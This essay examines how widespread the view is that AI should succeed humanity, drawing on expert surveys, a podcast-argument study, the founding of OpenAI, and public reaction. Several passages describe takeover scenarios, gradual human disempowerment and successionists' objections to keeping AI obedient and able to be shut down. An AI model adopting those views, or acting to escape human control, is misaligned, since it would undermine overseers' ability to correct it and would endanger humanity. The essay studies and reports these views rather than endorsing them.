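Researchers have surveyed AI experts about human extinction several times, but the results don't show how many experts hold the successor view. The best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The organisers asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They used three versions of the question, including one limited to the next 100 years and another about humans failing to control advanced AI. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the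 version.

These are forecasts. Someone who dreads human extinction and someone who would applaud it can both answer 10 percent.

Another question in the same series comes closer to asking about values, but it presupposes that human extinction is bad. As AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* shows, respondents assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, then say how likely they think various kinds of long-run impact on humanity are. The worst category, "extremely bad", has human extinction as its example. A successionist who thinks extinction could be good has no way to say so. He might even put the same future under "extremely good" if he counts the machines as humanity's descendants, as Moravec did.

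*AI hopes and fears in numbers*, from Katja Grace's group AI Impacts, warns against a similar mistake. It points out that a researcher who expects an extremely bad outcome doesn't necessarily support safety research, since he might think the situation is hopeless.

Some experts dislike the questions for other reasons. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the organisers had encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Questions about approval would need even more detail, because Faggella and Rees would answer differently depending on whether the successor was conscious, and many people would care whether humans had agreed to the change.

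According to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 percent of the researchers in one survey named out-of-control AI threatening human existence as their biggest worry. The other 97 percent can't be counted as successionists, because they may think the danger is remote or worry more about something else. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) describes what is probably the same survey, conducted by University College London with 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. That was before the first reasoning models, so opinions may have changed a good deal.

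The public also had trouble with these numbers. When Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread in September 2026, many people learned that AI researchers routinely give odds of 10 or 20 percent, or more, on catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic and a widespread question about why AI's builders would make something they think could destroy us. The odds are not evidence that the builders don't mind that outcome, though that is one possible answer.

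Researchers could easily ask about the view directly, but the answers would be hard to interpret if few people hold it. They could ask, "Would it be acceptable for AI to replace humanity if the AI were conscious and flourishing?" and then vary whether people die, whether they consent, and whether the AI is conscious. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 respondents really hold the view, and that another 40 aren't paying attention and tick yes or no at random. About 20 of those 40 would tick yes, so the survey would report about 3 percent support instead of 1 percent, and most of the yes answers would come from inattentive respondents.

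### Protector or successor, in 491 podcast episodes

Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong instead studied what people say unprompted. For *Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026), they collected 491 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, where AI researchers and executives often talk for two or three hours.

Language models summarised each guest's views on AI and then broke the summaries into "reasoning chains". Each chain consists of a conclusion and its supporting premises, including any the speaker left unstated. Two models did this separately, and a third compared their work and produced the final version. The models also labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgment. Two doctoral students checked the chains from 30 summaries and accepted 196 out of 200 without reservation.

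Of the guests' 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 were pessimistic and the rest were neutral. Koçak and colleagues grouped the supporting arguments under a few questions, including whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. They found 20 optimistic chains of argument on that question and 16 pessimistic ones.

Most of the optimistic chains have little to do with successionism. The most common argument, made by five speakers in six chains, is that superintelligence could save humanity from dangers such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Two other arguments come closer to welcoming a successor. One, found in four chains, is that machines could carry Earth's life and humanity's legacy into space even if biological humans died. The other, found in three more, is that a future of people, machines or hybrids isn't inherently threatening. By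 contrast, six speakers warn in seven chains that AI will make humans obsolete and take over the dominant role on Earth.

Some optimists say that machines can hibernate and repair themselves, so they can travel where fragile humans can't. Two speakers on the pessimistic side start from the same facts and conclude that biological intelligence is a brief phase and that the long-term future belongs to machines. The two groups disagree mainly about whether to welcome that future.

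Such disagreements about value are fairly rare in the debate over existential risk. The researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises underlying each conflict. On average, about 40 percent of these premises were claims about causes, 26 percent were forecasts, and only 11 percent were value judgments. Yann LeCun thinks the danger is exaggerated and Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable.

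This is some evidence that open successionism is unusual among prominent people who talk about AI. It can't give a percentage, because Fridman chooses his guests and some appear more than once. Guests may also keep an unpopular opinion to themselves. Speakers left more than 40 percent of their value judgments unstated, so the models had to infer them and could easily miss an unstated preference for machines. Koçak and colleagues caution that what people argue in public may differ from the reasoning behind their opinions.

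### Did a quarrel create OpenAI?

Even a rare view can change important decisions if someone influential holds it. The founding of OpenAI is the best candidate for such a decision, since Musk has said under oath that the company exists because Page called him a speciesist.

Emails disclosed in Musk's lawsuit complicate his story. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to him that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a kind of Manhattan Project, structured as a nonprofit so that the technology would belong to the world. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. On 24 June, Altman sent a more detailed plan for a laboratory, and Musk agreed to all of it.

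The best evidence suggests that the birthday party where Page called Musk a "speciesist" was in July. Altman had therefore already proposed OpenAI, and Musk had approved the outline, before the quarrel that supposedly led to its founding.

Musk's story could still be partly true. He says he and Page had argued about AI many times, and his biographer describes a similar quarrel in 2013. Those earlier arguments may be why he was so receptive to Altman's email. The insult at the party may then have strengthened his resolve while the laboratory was still only a plan. His state of mind mattered because he went on to provide much of the laboratory's early money and helped recruit Sutskever.

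But Musk had another reason to worry about Google, which had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. In a February 2016 email, he complained about what he saw as DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That is a fear of one company gaining too much power, which he could have had whatever Page thought of humans. Altman's first email doesn't mention Page's philosophy. On this evidence, the quarrel was one of several motives for Musk, who was one of several founders.

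A reader at Astral Codex Ten sides with Musk and argues that the dispute was never abstract, because Page ran Google, was acquiring DeepMind and was "putting serious effort into actually accomplishing this". Page was trying to build advanced AI, but nobody has produced a document showing that he bought DeepMind to bring about humanity's replacement. A search company also had many ordinary reasons to want the best machine-learning researchers.

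If Page's remark did help to create OpenAI, the company began partly as a defence against succession. Its founders announced in December 2015 that it would benefit humanity as a whole. It then became Google's strongest competitor, which may have brought superintelligence closer. A successionist might be pleased with that, but none of the founders seems to have intended it.

### Looking for a decision

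In the other, smaller case people mention, an employee of Musk's company xAI reportedly left in July 2025 after making remarks in favour of succession on social media. The order of events doesn't prove that the remarks caused the departure. If they did, the laboratory would have made a decision against successionism by parting with someone for holding the view, or for saying so in public.

No known design, release or policy decision was made for successionist reasons. No leading laboratory has published a document that gives humanity's replacement as a reason to train a model, weaken a safeguard or release a product early. Staff from policy institutes that help shape American AI policy attended the New York symposium, but nobody has traced a rule, or the absence of one, to a wish for AI to replace humanity.

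The clearest examples of people acting on this view come from outside the large laboratories. Levandowski founded a church, and Faggella organises meetings and interviews. Sutton has started a company to build the kind of AI he thinks will succeed us, but he presents the company as an attempt to understand intelligence.

The thin record is unsurprising, because a successionist inside a laboratory would have good reason not to write down his motives. Internal documents sometimes come out years later, as Musk's and Altman's emails did. Still, people who claim that the view steers the industry need evidence, and they can't count secrecy as evidence.

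### Competition explains most of it

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport thinks the companies' behaviour is enough evidence of their motive. He says they are "acting outside market interest" by developing tools they themselves describe as weapons, and that the likely motive is an anti-human ideology. It does seem odd for a business to advertise how dangerous its product is.

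But an AI that can find flaws in software can also help customers fix them, and a company that stops improving its models will lose customers, investors and staff to one that doesn't. Employees in the industry describe this pressure. Even if some of the companies' conduct makes no commercial sense, a different belief could explain it, such as that careful people should build superintelligence before careless people do.

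Profit and successionism both favour building more capable models quickly, so we can't infer a company's motive from its speed. They conflict over whether models should obey people. A company that wants to sell AI needs models that do what customers ask and stop when told to. A successionist of Sutton's kind objects to this obedience, and the people Samuel met think it wrong to align AI with human values at all. Samuel acknowledges that most AI companies aim for such alignment. They spend money on it and promise to keep the power to shut their models down. They may do this badly, but a company that meant to free its models would have little reason to try.

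Successionists could also influence events without changing any company's policy. A researcher who wouldn't mind human extinction might check a dangerous experiment less carefully, and nobody would notice. The safety researcher who gave the estimate of 1 to 10 percent worries more about what happens once alignment works, because a perfectly obedient AI would also obey an owner who didn't care whether humanity survived. He expects a small minority of such owners to let machines take over mining, manufacturing and transport until the economy no longer serves people, and he puts the chance of extinction this way at about 50 percent. That number is his own judgment, and competition could produce the same economy without any successionists. Still, his argument is a reason to think a small minority might matter more later than it does now.

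### The reaction against it

The opposing view has a much larger public following. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done "safely and controllably" and there was "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed it, including Bengio, Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

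The statement would allow superintelligence eventually, so someone who hopes for a worthy successor in the distant future could sign it in good conscience, but someone who shares Sutton's objection to the demand for control could not.

The institute, which campaigns on superhuman AI, also published a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64 percent said either that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or that it should never be developed, and 5 percent wanted it as fast as possible. The 5 percent aren't necessarily successionists, since most of them may be hoping for cures or higher wages. Replacing humanity would presumably have even less support than building superhuman AI quickly.

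In January 2026, Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* went beyond a pause and called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems, arguing that human extinction may be more likely than not. The essay considers both a sudden disaster with a rogue AI and a gradual loss of human power. Neither scenario requires anyone to want AI to succeed humanity, and most such appeals don't depend on anyone wanting that either. The AI company employees who asked in July 2026 for the means to slow down, for example, blamed competition.

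Bengio is an exception, because he was answering the successionists directly. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Sutton said that biological extinction was "not the point", since the light of human consciousness could go on "without meat humans". Bengio said that what Sutton and Page want "should be criminalized". When the reporter asked what he would outlaw, he said deliberately creating AI that pursues its own interests and is strong enough to defeat humanity. The ban would leave people free to argue for succession. It would also cover a company that built such a system purely for profit, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether the builder wanted humanity replaced.
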